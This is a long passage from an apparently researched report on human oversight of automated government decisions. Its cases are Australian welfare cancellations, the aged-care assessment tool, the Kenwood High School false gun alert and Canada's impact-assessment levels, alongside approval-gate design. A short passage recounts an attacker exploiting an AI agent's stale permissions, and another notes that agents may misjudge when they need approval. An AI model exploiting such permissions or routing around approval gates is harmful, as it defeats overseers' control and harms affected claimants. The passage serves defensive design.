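DEWR believed that the amendment only brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. They later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it was "never designed to support automation of decisions". Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" from the draft and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR replied that it did not intend to change any processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

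Quality checks did not help because they started from the same assumption, that automatic cancellation was lawful. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, and Services Australia looked for decisions that legislation or policy did not support. To both agencies, a cancelled payment looked like evidence that the system was working. The Ombudsman's March 2025 guide on automated decisions recommends testing a system against the legislation itself, repeating the test after every modification and monitoring decisions throughout the system's life. Monitoring matters most here because the law had changed and the software had not. An agency that retested only after modifying its software would have had no reason to retest.

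Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice on it, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, nearly ten months after the first warning. It did not announce the pause at the time and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman left open whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when the legal position was still uncertain, but thought the department knew enough to stop after the March draft. By continuing, DEWR passed the risk of unlawful decisions on to job seekers.

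As a safeguard, the 2022 legislation also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on fair procedure, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. By August 2025, more than three years later, only a draft existed. DEWR said it had waited for government-wide work on automated decisions after the Robodebt inquiry. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the framework and revised it later. The framework might not have prevented the cancellations. It called for quality assurance of the technology, but the agencies' existing checks had failed because the people running them misunderstood the law.

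Both agencies accepted the recommendations addressed to them. DEWR acknowledged that its checks were split between legal, policy and operational teams and did not match the complexity of the system. In a separate review completed in June 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

The second report, in December 2025, dealt largely with the attempt to put things right. DEWR had decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December it had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000, or roughly A$1,445 each. Because no official had used the discretion at the time, DEWR staff had to work out, up to three years later, how one would have used it. People they turned down could send in more information but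 had to find it themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman said this was neither fair nor reasonable, since the agencies had made the error.

DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepts the recommendations that concern the department. The government has since announced A$44 million to fix known problems in the scheme, most of it to go towards human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

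An AI system can misread the facts, an error that was not at issue in these cancellations. But as in the cancellations, nobody might decide whether to act on a correct reading. This could happen if the benefits agency asks caseworkers to confirm the AI system's readings but leaves the suspension trigger as it is. More accurate readings would not fix this, because the fault lies in what happens after a correct reading.

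### What a reviewer needs

The EU guidelines require a person to have authority and competence for their involvement to count as meaningful. There is also a strong case for requiring information, based on the Australian reports, and time, based on simple arithmetic.

A reviewer has authority when both the law and the software allow them to refuse an action. From April 2022, the Australian officials had the legal power to spare someone a cancellation, but the software had no step where they could use it. According to the Ombudsman's March 2025 guide, a system should not constrain officials in using a discretion or lead them to overlook something the statute requires them to consider. Courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, so the guide also recommends that agencies get independent legal advice before automating one.

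Competence includes knowing the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended annual training for officials who make such decisions, including in how to exercise discretion. When the result comes from an AI system, the reviewer also needs to know how that system tends to fail. A caseworker who knows that only 38 per cent of the flags are right, and that one-off bonuses cause many of the errors, can look for bonuses.

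A reviewer's lack of information is easy to overlook, because the reviewer can still fill in every field on the form. In the cases the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined, providers' notes on job seekers were minimal and generic, so the outcome depended heavily on how well people could explain their circumstances to an official they had never dealt with. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia found that 51 per cent of the people it assessed could not meet the duties their providers had set. For about 60 per cent of that group, the main reason was something they had only just disclosed. Someone who was too ashamed to mention being homeless, or who thought the provider had already recorded it, could easily have ended up in the Penalty Zone.

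At the benefits agency, a caseworker deciding on a suspension needs the claimant's letters, the household's other income and, ideally, the date the rent is due, as well as the payslip.

The time available limits what a reviewer can check. If one caseworker has to clear all 474 flags in an eight-hour day, she has about a minute for each, which may be enough to compare two numbers but not to phone a claimant. Giving every flag 15 minutes would take her almost 15 working days. If she instead spent five minutes validating each flag and 15 more on each of the 180 that turned out to be right, the work would take between ten and eleven days. Separating validation from the decision can therefore save time, provided that the agency still carries out the second step. A reviewer may miss an error even when all these conditions are met, but she is unlikely to catch one without them.

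### Assessors who cannot change the result

In Australia's system for assessing older people's care needs, competent reviewers have plenty of information but almost no authority. Since November 2025, the government has required the use of the Integrated Assessment Tool. A trained assessor visits or telephones an older person and records their health, mobility and circumstances. An algorithm then uses this information to determine how much home care the government will fund. Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the assessor cannot change the resulting funding classification, even if it contradicts their clinical judgement. A separate algorithm determines how urgently the person needs support.

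The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so this is not machine learning either. The health department also insists that the tool is not AI, according to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025).

Assessors were originally supposed to have the last word, and HelloCare reported that guidance from May 2025 still allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results. But a Senate inquiry was told that officials had decided to remove this power before the 2024–25 budget, about a year before that guidance, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm. In effect, they supply its input but do not authorise the outcome, even though they may be the only people in the process who have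 met the applicant.

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method distributes it consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument, because two assessors can judge the same person differently, and unrestricted overrides would favour people with generous assessors. But it is a better argument for limiting overrides and requiring written reasons than for abolishing them. Consistency is also less valuable if the algorithm is consistently wrong about certain people. In June 2026 the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. An assessor who met such a patient could presumably have seen the urgency at once.

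Nobody has established how often the tool is wrong. It combines 11 separate assessment instruments, each with its own error rate, and no studies show how well the combined result predicts the care people later need, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. The department cites 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, but Liao reports that the algorithm was never trialled before it was introduced. Both accounts could be accurate, because the 2023 trials tested the tool's questions, and the Ombudsman has objected that they involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

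Requests for review offer some evidence about the error rate but cannot establish it. The department received 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the 2024–25 financial year under the old system. It reported upholding 92 results and changing or setting aside 132, which is 59 per cent of those 224. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result, so the error rate among all applicants is probably much lower.

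The Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the system unreasonably and not adequately explained how an assessor's answers lead to a result. He did not test whether the results were clinically correct. He recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and referred to a narrower procedure for complex cases.

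The department lets assessors reopen and amend a completed assessment, but not override its result. Experts in the sector call this a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Amending helps if the assessor entered something wrongly. But if every answer is accurate and the result still seems wrong, the assessor can change the result only by changing a true answer. The file would then describe the patient as sicker than they are, with no record that the assessor disagreed with the result, and the people responsible for the algorithm would lose the evidence they need to correct it.

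As of late November 2026, assessors still had no power to override the tool. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. A bill by the opposition senator Anne Ruston would go further and let qualified assessors vary the results. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that a Senate committee has also called for immediate legislation to allow overrides, but points out that an override would not repair the scoring. Assessors could correct individual results they recognised as wrong, but the algorithm would keep making the same mistakes.

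## Approval gates: holding an action until a person releases it

The algorithm's result in Australian aged-care assessments takes effect even when the assessor disagrees with it. An approval gate would hold the result as a proposal until an authorised person released it. With a gate at the benefits agency, the household would keep its payment unless a caseworker approved the suspension.

### How the software waits

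Many workflow programs offer such gates. One is Temporal, whose *Approval Pattern* documentation describes workflows in which "execution blocks until an external decision is made".

When the agency's workflow reaches the suspension, the software stores the action as pending instead of carrying it out. The record needs to include the claimant, the payment, the planned date and the evidence. The program doesn't have to keep running while it waits. In example code from Microsoft, the workflow stays inactive until an answer arrives, so the agency could restart its servers or install an update while a caseworker was deciding.

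The software then notifies a reviewer. In *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, it sends an email and the workflow continues once the user approves. The agency's developers decide what the message contains. "Suspend payment 4711?" with two buttons would work technically, but it would leave out the evidence the caseworker needs.

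A caseworker may have 40 proposals open at once, so the software has to match each answer to the right action. In AWS's *Create a callback pattern example with Amazon SQS, Amazon SNS, and Lambda*, a paused task waits until it gets back a token, a code the software generated when that task started. Because each token belongs to one task, an approval of payment 4711 cannot release the suspension of payment 4712. Serverless Land's *Human in the Loop*, a ready-made design for the same software, puts the token in the message to the reviewer and can start a different next step depending on the outcome.

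However, the token identifies only the paused task, not what the caseworker saw. If her screen showed a one-month suspension but the stored action was for three months, her answer would still match the paused task. A stricter design also stores a digital fingerprint of the text and figures on her screen and compares it with the action before carrying it out.

The workflow resumes once the answer arrives. Temporal's documentation recommends recording who answered, when and why, and supporting rejection and escalation as well as approval.

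The approval gate won't work if the payment system keeps its old trigger, because that system would still receive "no longer eligible" and stop the payment while the caseworker was reading the payslip. The agency has to remove the trigger and make the payment system accept suspensions only from the workflow with the gate.

### When nobody answers

A gate also needs a time-out default, a rule for proposals that nobody answers in time. The software can cancel the action, carry it out or pass it to someone else.

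Suppose the caseworkers review 250 of the day's 300 proposals. If the software cancels the other 50 proposals, about 47 claimants who are over the limit keep their payments for now, and the agency may have to recover the money later. If it carries them out, two or three households a day lose a payment because of an error that nobody had time to look for.

If the system carries out proposals that nobody has answered, the gate only gives caseworkers a chance to object. They are then "on the loop", able to stop an action, rather than "in the loop", where their approval is required. A suspension that takes effect when a timer runs out would probably count as solely automated under Article 22. This default also gives the agency a poor incentive, because more suspensions go through when it employs fewer caseworkers.

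Cancelling an unanswered request is usually safer when the action would take something from a person. Microsoft's example code does this, marking a request as expired after 72 hours without a response. A request that arrives at 5 p.m. on Friday would then expire at 5 p.m. on Monday, leaving the caseworker only one working day to deal with it. For an emergency grant or an ambulance, cancelling may be the most harmful default, since the person gets no help if nobody reviews the request in time.

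In Microsoft's training unit *Exercise*, learners build a workflow that escalates a project proposal if nobody approves it in time. Escalation helps when one caseworker is ill, but much less when the whole office is overloaded. Reviewing the 50 leftover proposals at five minutes each would take a supervisor more than four hours a day. The supervisor may not answer in time either, so the agency still has to decide whether to cancel or proceed without approval.

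An answer can also arrive too late. In Microsoft's code, the workflow continues when the approval arrives or the time limit ends, whichever comes first. A caseworker who clicks "approve" a minute after the limit should see that her click had no effect. Otherwise she might tell the claimant about a suspension that never happened.

### Who may approve, and how many at a time

The software has to check that the person who answers is authorised to approve the action. If the email contains a link that approves the suspension, anyone who receives a forwarded copy may be able to use it, unless the link leads to a login page. Some email security programs open links automatically to check them for viruses, which could approve a suspension without anyone clicking. An AI agent that proposes actions must not have access to an account that can approve them.

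Some agencies require two approvers. If one caseworker missed 20 per cent of the AI system's errors, three of the day's 15 errors would get through. If a second caseworker checked independently and missed the same share, 0.6 a day would get through, or about three a week. But if she can see that a colleague has already approved the action, she may look less carefully. If she missed half of the errors her colleague missed, 1.5 a day would get through.

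The second check can also double the work, from 25 hours a day to 50, and it blocks more correct suspensions. If each approver wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the 285 correct proposals, one approver blocks about six and two block about 11. Two approvers therefore make most sense where a wrong action does much more harm than a wrong refusal.

Approving actions in batches saves time, but a large batch almost certainly contains errors. At 95 per cent precision, the chance that 20 proposals are all correct is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. For 100 proposals it is 0.6 per cent. A manager who releases 100 suspensions with one click is approving about five wrongful ones without knowing which.

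Seeing many proposals together can reveal errors that are hard to spot when reviewing them one at a time. If sixty proposed suspensions all involve employees of the same supermarket chain, a Christmas bonus might have triggered them. The agency could therefore group proposals on the screen but still require a separate answer for each.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Safeguards must ensure that the system's user takes no action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

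For example, if a camera at a city-run stadium matched a visitor with a photograph of a banned fan, two members of staff would each have to compare the images before anyone turned the visitor away. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph.

Strictly speaking, Article 14(5) requires validation by two people. They must confirm that the match is correct, but neither has to decide whether turning the visitor away is appropriate. The rule still works as a gate in that it holds the action until both have answered. According to the Act's recitals, the two people may come from different organisations, one may be the system's operator, and an automatic record of their separate checks can be sufficient.

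In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the two-person requirement does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A national parliament could therefore drop it for the police, although a wrong match by the police can lead to an arrest. The argument for the exception is speed, since a suspect may have left the station before a second officer has looked at the picture. But this justifies an exception for urgent cases better than one for a whole field of work.

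The rule is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification. The National Law Review confirms that the delay covers AI in law enforcement. Public bodies that buy such a system now have about a year to build in the second check.

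### When the facts change in the meantime

An approval that was correct when a caseworker gave it can be wrong by the time the software acts. Suppose she approves a suspension on Monday, the claimant's letter explaining the bonus arrives on Tuesday, and the payment run is on Thursday. If the workflow checks only for an approval, it will stop the payment even though the agency has had the explanation for two days.

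In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They warn that if software checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated permission. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer support system. Because the AI agent relies on stored permissions, the attacker can use account functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

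The benefits agency could store the version number of the claimant's file with each proposal and check it against the current version just before acting. If the file had changed, the approval would lapse and the proposal would return to the caseworker. The agency would have to decide which changes count. If a new telephone number cancels an approval, caseworkers will have to approve the same suspensions repeatedly. If only a new payslip does, the approval will stand even after the letter about the bonus arrives. An expiry date for approvals would limit the damage from changes the developers didn't think of.

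### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

A refusal must reach everyone who might act on the original message, so in the benefits agency it must stop the fraud team's flag as well as the suspension. The agency could have a later event, "suspension approved", trigger every action that affects claimants, and send the raw result only to the statistics unit. Otherwise it must also send a "rejected" event and make sure that every subscriber acts on it.

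At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, people rejected a false gun alert almost at once, but armed police came anyway. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside the school with friends after football practice and had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, an AI system that searches the school system's camera images for guns, flagged an object in his hand.

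Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image first. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the image closely resembled someone holding a gun, so staff verified it and forwarded it to the school system within seconds.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the school system's second check. Trained safety staff at the central office either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should take further action. This amounts to an approval gate for calling the police. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

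The school system gave this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it. |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. |
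| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The Baltimore Banner gives the same times but attributes them to the school system, so it does not independently confirm them. By these times, the principal called 11 minutes after the cancellation, and the first officer arrived six minutes later.

The police ordered the teenagers to the ground at gunpoint, and handcuffed and searched Allen. He said they found only the Doritos bag. Afterwards they showed him the image. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage in which several officers looked at the image and concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon.

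Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal had missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The principal tried to contact safety staff but noticed the cancellation only after talking to police, who said they had cleared the school grounds.

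Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal and the resource officer made the calls that brought the patrol. A newspaper report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* says that the AI system called the police, but it did not. A program that acted on alerts without a person could fail in the same way if its developers had set it up to receive alerts but not cancellations.

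### Who was at fault

The people involved disagreed about what had failed. Superintendent Myriam Rogers said that the program "is based on human verification" and had done what it was supposed to do. The school system's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, but later said that administrators are expected to work with the central security staff. If the spokeswoman was unsure of the procedure, a principal who thought she was looking at a gun could hardly be expected to remember it.

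Omnilert also said its technology had worked as intended. Its spokesman blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said the object still looked like a gun to most people. Allen disagreed, saying, "It looked like a bag of chips." The police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had at the time.

County councilman Julian Jones called for a review and later commended the school system and the police for carrying it out. He agreed with them that staff needed annual retraining. Parker and Pryce report in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained* that his colleague Izzy Patoka called the incident "a complete failure of the AI system" and thought the police had been caught in the middle. In the neighbouring city of Baltimore, councilman Mark Conway proposed hearings on AI surveillance, including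 how public bodies buy it.

Patoka's explanation is incomplete. Omnilert's staff confirmed the AI system's mistaken alert, but the school system's reviewers corrected it within two minutes. Their decision controlled only the route to the police through the central safety office. The principal had received the same alert and could also reach the police through the resource officer, without anyone having to check whether the alert was still active.

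The inspector general's figures also suggest that the county's system of human checks was far better than sending a patrol to every flagged object. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts they forwarded required police notification. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 alerts, of which fewer than four would require police notification.

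The investigators recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. The school system provided no attendance records, so the investigators could not verify that it had trained administrators before introducing Omnilert. It accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School some weeks after the Kenwood incident, and that they found no weapon.

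Training alone is a weak remedy because the next principal may also check a phone in a hurry. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team, whose director told The Baltimore Banner that "Principals are not security experts". This closes the second route, but principals then learn of a real gun only when the security team calls them.

A police dispatcher could instead ask whether the caller has seen a gun or only received an alert and, if it was only an alert, check its status. The dispatcher should not hold back a patrol when someone has seen a weapon, whatever the alert system shows. Cancelling later is unreliable because the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, as the inspector general pointed out in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

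On 17 November 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school system and several officials. They allege that the school system used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). That allegation is hard to take literally given the published procedure, but the procedure did not protect the students. They seek damages and a court order stopping the schools and police from using Omnilert until they have adequate verification and training.

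They also allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original footage. If so, this helps explain how the cancellation got lost, because a screenshot doesn't change when someone cancels the alert. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (Eberhart, 2026) reports law professor Michele Gilman's view that mistakes by school officials and police do not necessarily erase the company's own negligence. The court has not yet decided any of this.

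### Who decides that an action needs approval

A gate only stops the actions that someone has routed through it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that a system's designers or operators, rather than the AI agent, decide when it needs human approval. An agent that misinterprets a situation may also misjudge whether it needs help. If the document reader sent only low-confidence readings for approval, it might misread a bonus as a regular wage with high confidence and suspend a payment without approval.

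*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes how developers can build such a decision into software. Fixed rules first block forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and send everything else to a person. In the benefits agency, an agent could never delete a claimant's file, could always request a missing payslip page, and would need approval for a suspension. An action the developers had not foreseen would also go to a person, but only if the agent itself was attempting it, so this would not have covered the ticket closures in the Canadian case study.

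Approval during operation is already common in commercial products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found it in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, but they warn that frequent requests can tire users into approving without thinking.

The six agencies recommend that an agent stop and escalate uncertain cases to a human reviewer by default. They also advise against letting the agent decide when it needs approval, although it may have to recognise uncertainty itself. Designers can follow both recommendations if uncertainty can only add to the approvals they already require. The document reader could then refer a blurred payslip to a reviewer, but it would still need approval for a suspension even if the payslip was easy to read.

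The agencies would also let several AI agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, but when the stakes are high they also want a person's approval. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it may seem, because three agents built on the same model could all mistake the same bonus for a wage. Their three approvals would therefore give the agency little more assurance than one.

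## Which actions need approval

A common view is that designers should decide which of an AI agent's actions need human approval based on what each action can do to someone, whatever kind of software carries it out. On this view, a ten-line program that stops a pension should wait for an official's approval, while a large language model that sorts the agency's post by department can run without it.

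The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. In a checklist on human intervention, it calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where a system is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches where the risk is lower (EDPS, 2026). This approach requires officials to agree in advance which risks are high. Canada's federal government does this with a points system.

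### Canada's points system

A Canadian federal department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it starts using an automated decision system. It answers the questions at the design stage and again before launch, to check that the answers fit the system it has built. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions measure risk and 41 measure what the department does to reduce it.

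The risk questions carry up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. The department has to say whether the effects of a decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible, and how long they could last. It rates the possible effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances separately. It also has to say how badly the system could affect people by wrongly including or overlooking them. In the benefits agency, this would cover the households the system wrongly flags.

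A department can earn up to 77 points on the other 41 questions, which cover consultations, data quality, fair procedure and privacy. If it earns at least 80 per cent of those points (62), it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

| Level | Expected impact | Score | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
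| II | Moderate | 26–50% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | High | 51–75% | A person |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | A person |

The last column follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive as it stood in 2023, before the Government of Canada amended it in June 2025. The government's draft of the amendment, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), keeps the distinction between levels II and III. Its May 2026 description of the questionnaire also confirms that human involvement increases with the level, so the amended directive very probably keeps the distinction too. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting a US AI risk framework to Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for departments to bring existing systems into compliance.

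Under the draft, people should take part in quality assurance at levels I and II, where they can also override the system's decisions. At levels III and IV, they should review the system's results for "accuracy and appropriateness", so a caseworker would have to check the reading of the payslip and consider whether a suspension was the right response.

The deduction for good safeguards can determine whether a person has to be involved. Suppose a project scores 90 risk points, or 53 per cent, which puts it at level III. If the department also earns 62 points for its safeguards, the score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the project drops to level II. The department might have earned those points by consulting lawyers, documenting its data and offering a way to appeal. These measures are useful, but none of them has an official review the individual case before the system acts.

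The weights are also open to criticism. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question would get 52 points for those answers. If it scored nothing elsewhere, its total would be 31 per cent and it could run without direct human involvement. A real system with such effects would almost certainly score more, for instance for using personal data. But it would need about 34 more points to reach level III, and those would come from questions on matters such as who collected the data and whether the project faces public scrutiny. An agency that mainly cares about irreversible harm would do better to require a human decision whenever the answer is "irreversible", regardless of the total.

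Errors can still harm people when a system has a low impact level. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning system that helps manage employment insurance work show a risk score of 30 and impact level I, under an earlier version of the assessment tool. Under one safeguard described there, officers recalculate a file if the client inquires about it. This does not help clients who have no reason to suspect a mistake.

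### Rules for single actions

The Canadian assessment gives a whole project one level. But the benefits agency's document reader can trigger a line in a chart, a letter or a suspension, and these hardly need the same treatment. AI agents choose among many possible actions, so in 2026 the Government of Canada added guidance for them that applies to each action separately.

The guidance generally requires a person to confirm any action that alters a system's state. A department may omit this step only if the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible". Adding a label to an internal draft meets both conditions. Changing the bank account on a claimant's file takes seconds to reverse, but its impact is not low, because if the payment run happens first, a month's rent goes to the wrong person. An acknowledgement letter has little impact but cannot be recalled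 once sent, so it also needs confirmation.

A literal reading of the guidance would thus require a person to confirm every acknowledgement letter an agent sends, while a conventional program at level I could send the same letter on its own. There is some reason to treat them differently, because a conventional program sends the letter its developers wrote, whereas an agent may write something new each time or send it to the wrong person. But if the agent can only fill a name and a date into a fixed letter, the difference largely disappears, and I think a department could reasonably treat the two alike.

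The word "demonstrably" means that a department has to show that the impact is low before it drops the confirmation step, rather than drop it and wait for complaints. The guidance also calls for a plan that covers how much oversight the agent will need, who will pay for it and how to deal with reviewers' fatigue.

Other governments leave agencies more freedom. In June 2026, the Australian Government published an AI agents addendum to its technical standard. Agencies must keep a person either in the loop or on the loop, and the addendum lists processes for human intervention in "irreversible or high-risk actions". This wording covers irreversible actions even if the risk seems small. But a supervisor on the loop may be able to intervene only after an agent has deleted a file.

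Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, is closer to Canada's guidance. It recommends human approval at certain checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually. The framework is voluntary and addresses companies as much as public bodies. Its checkpoint for unusual behaviour covers cases that a fixed list of actions can miss. An agent that normally updates 20 records an hour would have to stop for approval if it suddenly tried to update 4,000, even if each update were harmless.

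In the United States, the White House's budget office set the federal rule in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. This is similar to the SCHUFA test of whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

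For high-impact uses, US federal agencies had until April 2026 to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. They must also provide suitable human oversight, but the memorandum does not require a person to approve each action. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice in some circumstances. An agency could therefore suspend a benefit automatically if it considered human oversight and an appeal sufficient and no other law prevented it.

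New York State came close to a stricter rule. The LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, would originally have barred state agencies from using automated systems for many decisions about benefits and rights without meaningful human review. Legislators narrowed it in early 2025, and it no longer appears to contain a general duty of human review. The amended law mainly requires agencies to disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions and the state to keep an inventory of its AI systems, and it protects public employees from displacement by AI. New York welfare claimants still have an older protection that applies whether or not a decision is automated. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case from New York City, the US Supreme Court held that a claimant must get a hearing before the authorities end welfare payments.

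### Automating only favourable outcomes

A simpler rule is to let software approve applications but never refuse them. Someone who gets a permit within a minute has little reason to object, and every application the software doesn't approve goes to an official. The rule requires no scoring or forecast of harm, which is probably why governments like it for large numbers of applications.

Canada automates only part of the decision on visitor visas. According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, software approves the eligibility of routine applications from abroad. An officer then assesses whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. The immigration department, IRCC, introduced the system in 2018 for applicants from China and India and extended it to all other countries in January 2022. IRCC's *Question Period Note*, a 2025 briefing for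 the minister, states that none of the department's AI tools can make or recommend refusals.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's impact assessment of this system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The department placed the system at level II. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software automates only positive results. Officers learn neither the sorting rules nor the system's analysis of an application, which should prevent them from copying its conclusion. If the easy cases no longer need an eligibility check, officers may still guess something from the pile an application arrives in.

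Visa applicants on Reddit wrote about waiting. One said the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. Another was expecting a baby in November. The department had already refused her parents a visa once, and she did not know whether to apply again immediately or wait until the following year. Das and colleagues argue that the official assessment does not adequately capture this kind of burden. Their evidence is limited, since only about 5 per cent of the 3,227 posts they collected fell into the groups they analysed, and people whose visas arrive quickly have less reason to post. The posts also cannot show whether the sorting caused any particular delay. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that people who wait for months often have no way of knowing whether the software sorted their case.

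A delay can be unfair even if every final decision is correct. Suppose applications that software approves take five days and those it sends to an official take 60. If it sends 30 per cent of one nationality's applications to an official but only 10 per cent of another's, the average waits are 21.5 and 10.5 days. Checking only refusals would miss this difference if both groups were refused at the same rate.

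Britain's Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. *When is a decision automated?* reports that the department defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Campaigners challenged it in court, and the Home Office promised in August 2020, before a hearing, to stop using it, so no judge ruled on the argument. The case still shows that sorting can raise a serious legal question even when officials make all the refusals.

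The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen travellers who do not need a visa for most EU countries. The system compares each application with police and border databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. If nothing matches, it issues the authorisation automatically. Staff review an application only if something matches, and a national authority then decides. The authority may not refuse an application automatically because a screening rule flagged the traveller. The EU scheduled the start for the last quarter of 2026, followed by a transitional period.

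Most ETIAS applicants should get an answer within minutes. Those whom the system flags may wait four days, or up to 30 more if the authority invites them to an interview. A four-day wait will hardly matter to someone who applies a month before a holiday, but it may amount to a refusal for someone trying to reach a dying parent. The screening rules can use characteristics such as age range, nationality and occupation, so the same groups may face delays repeatedly.

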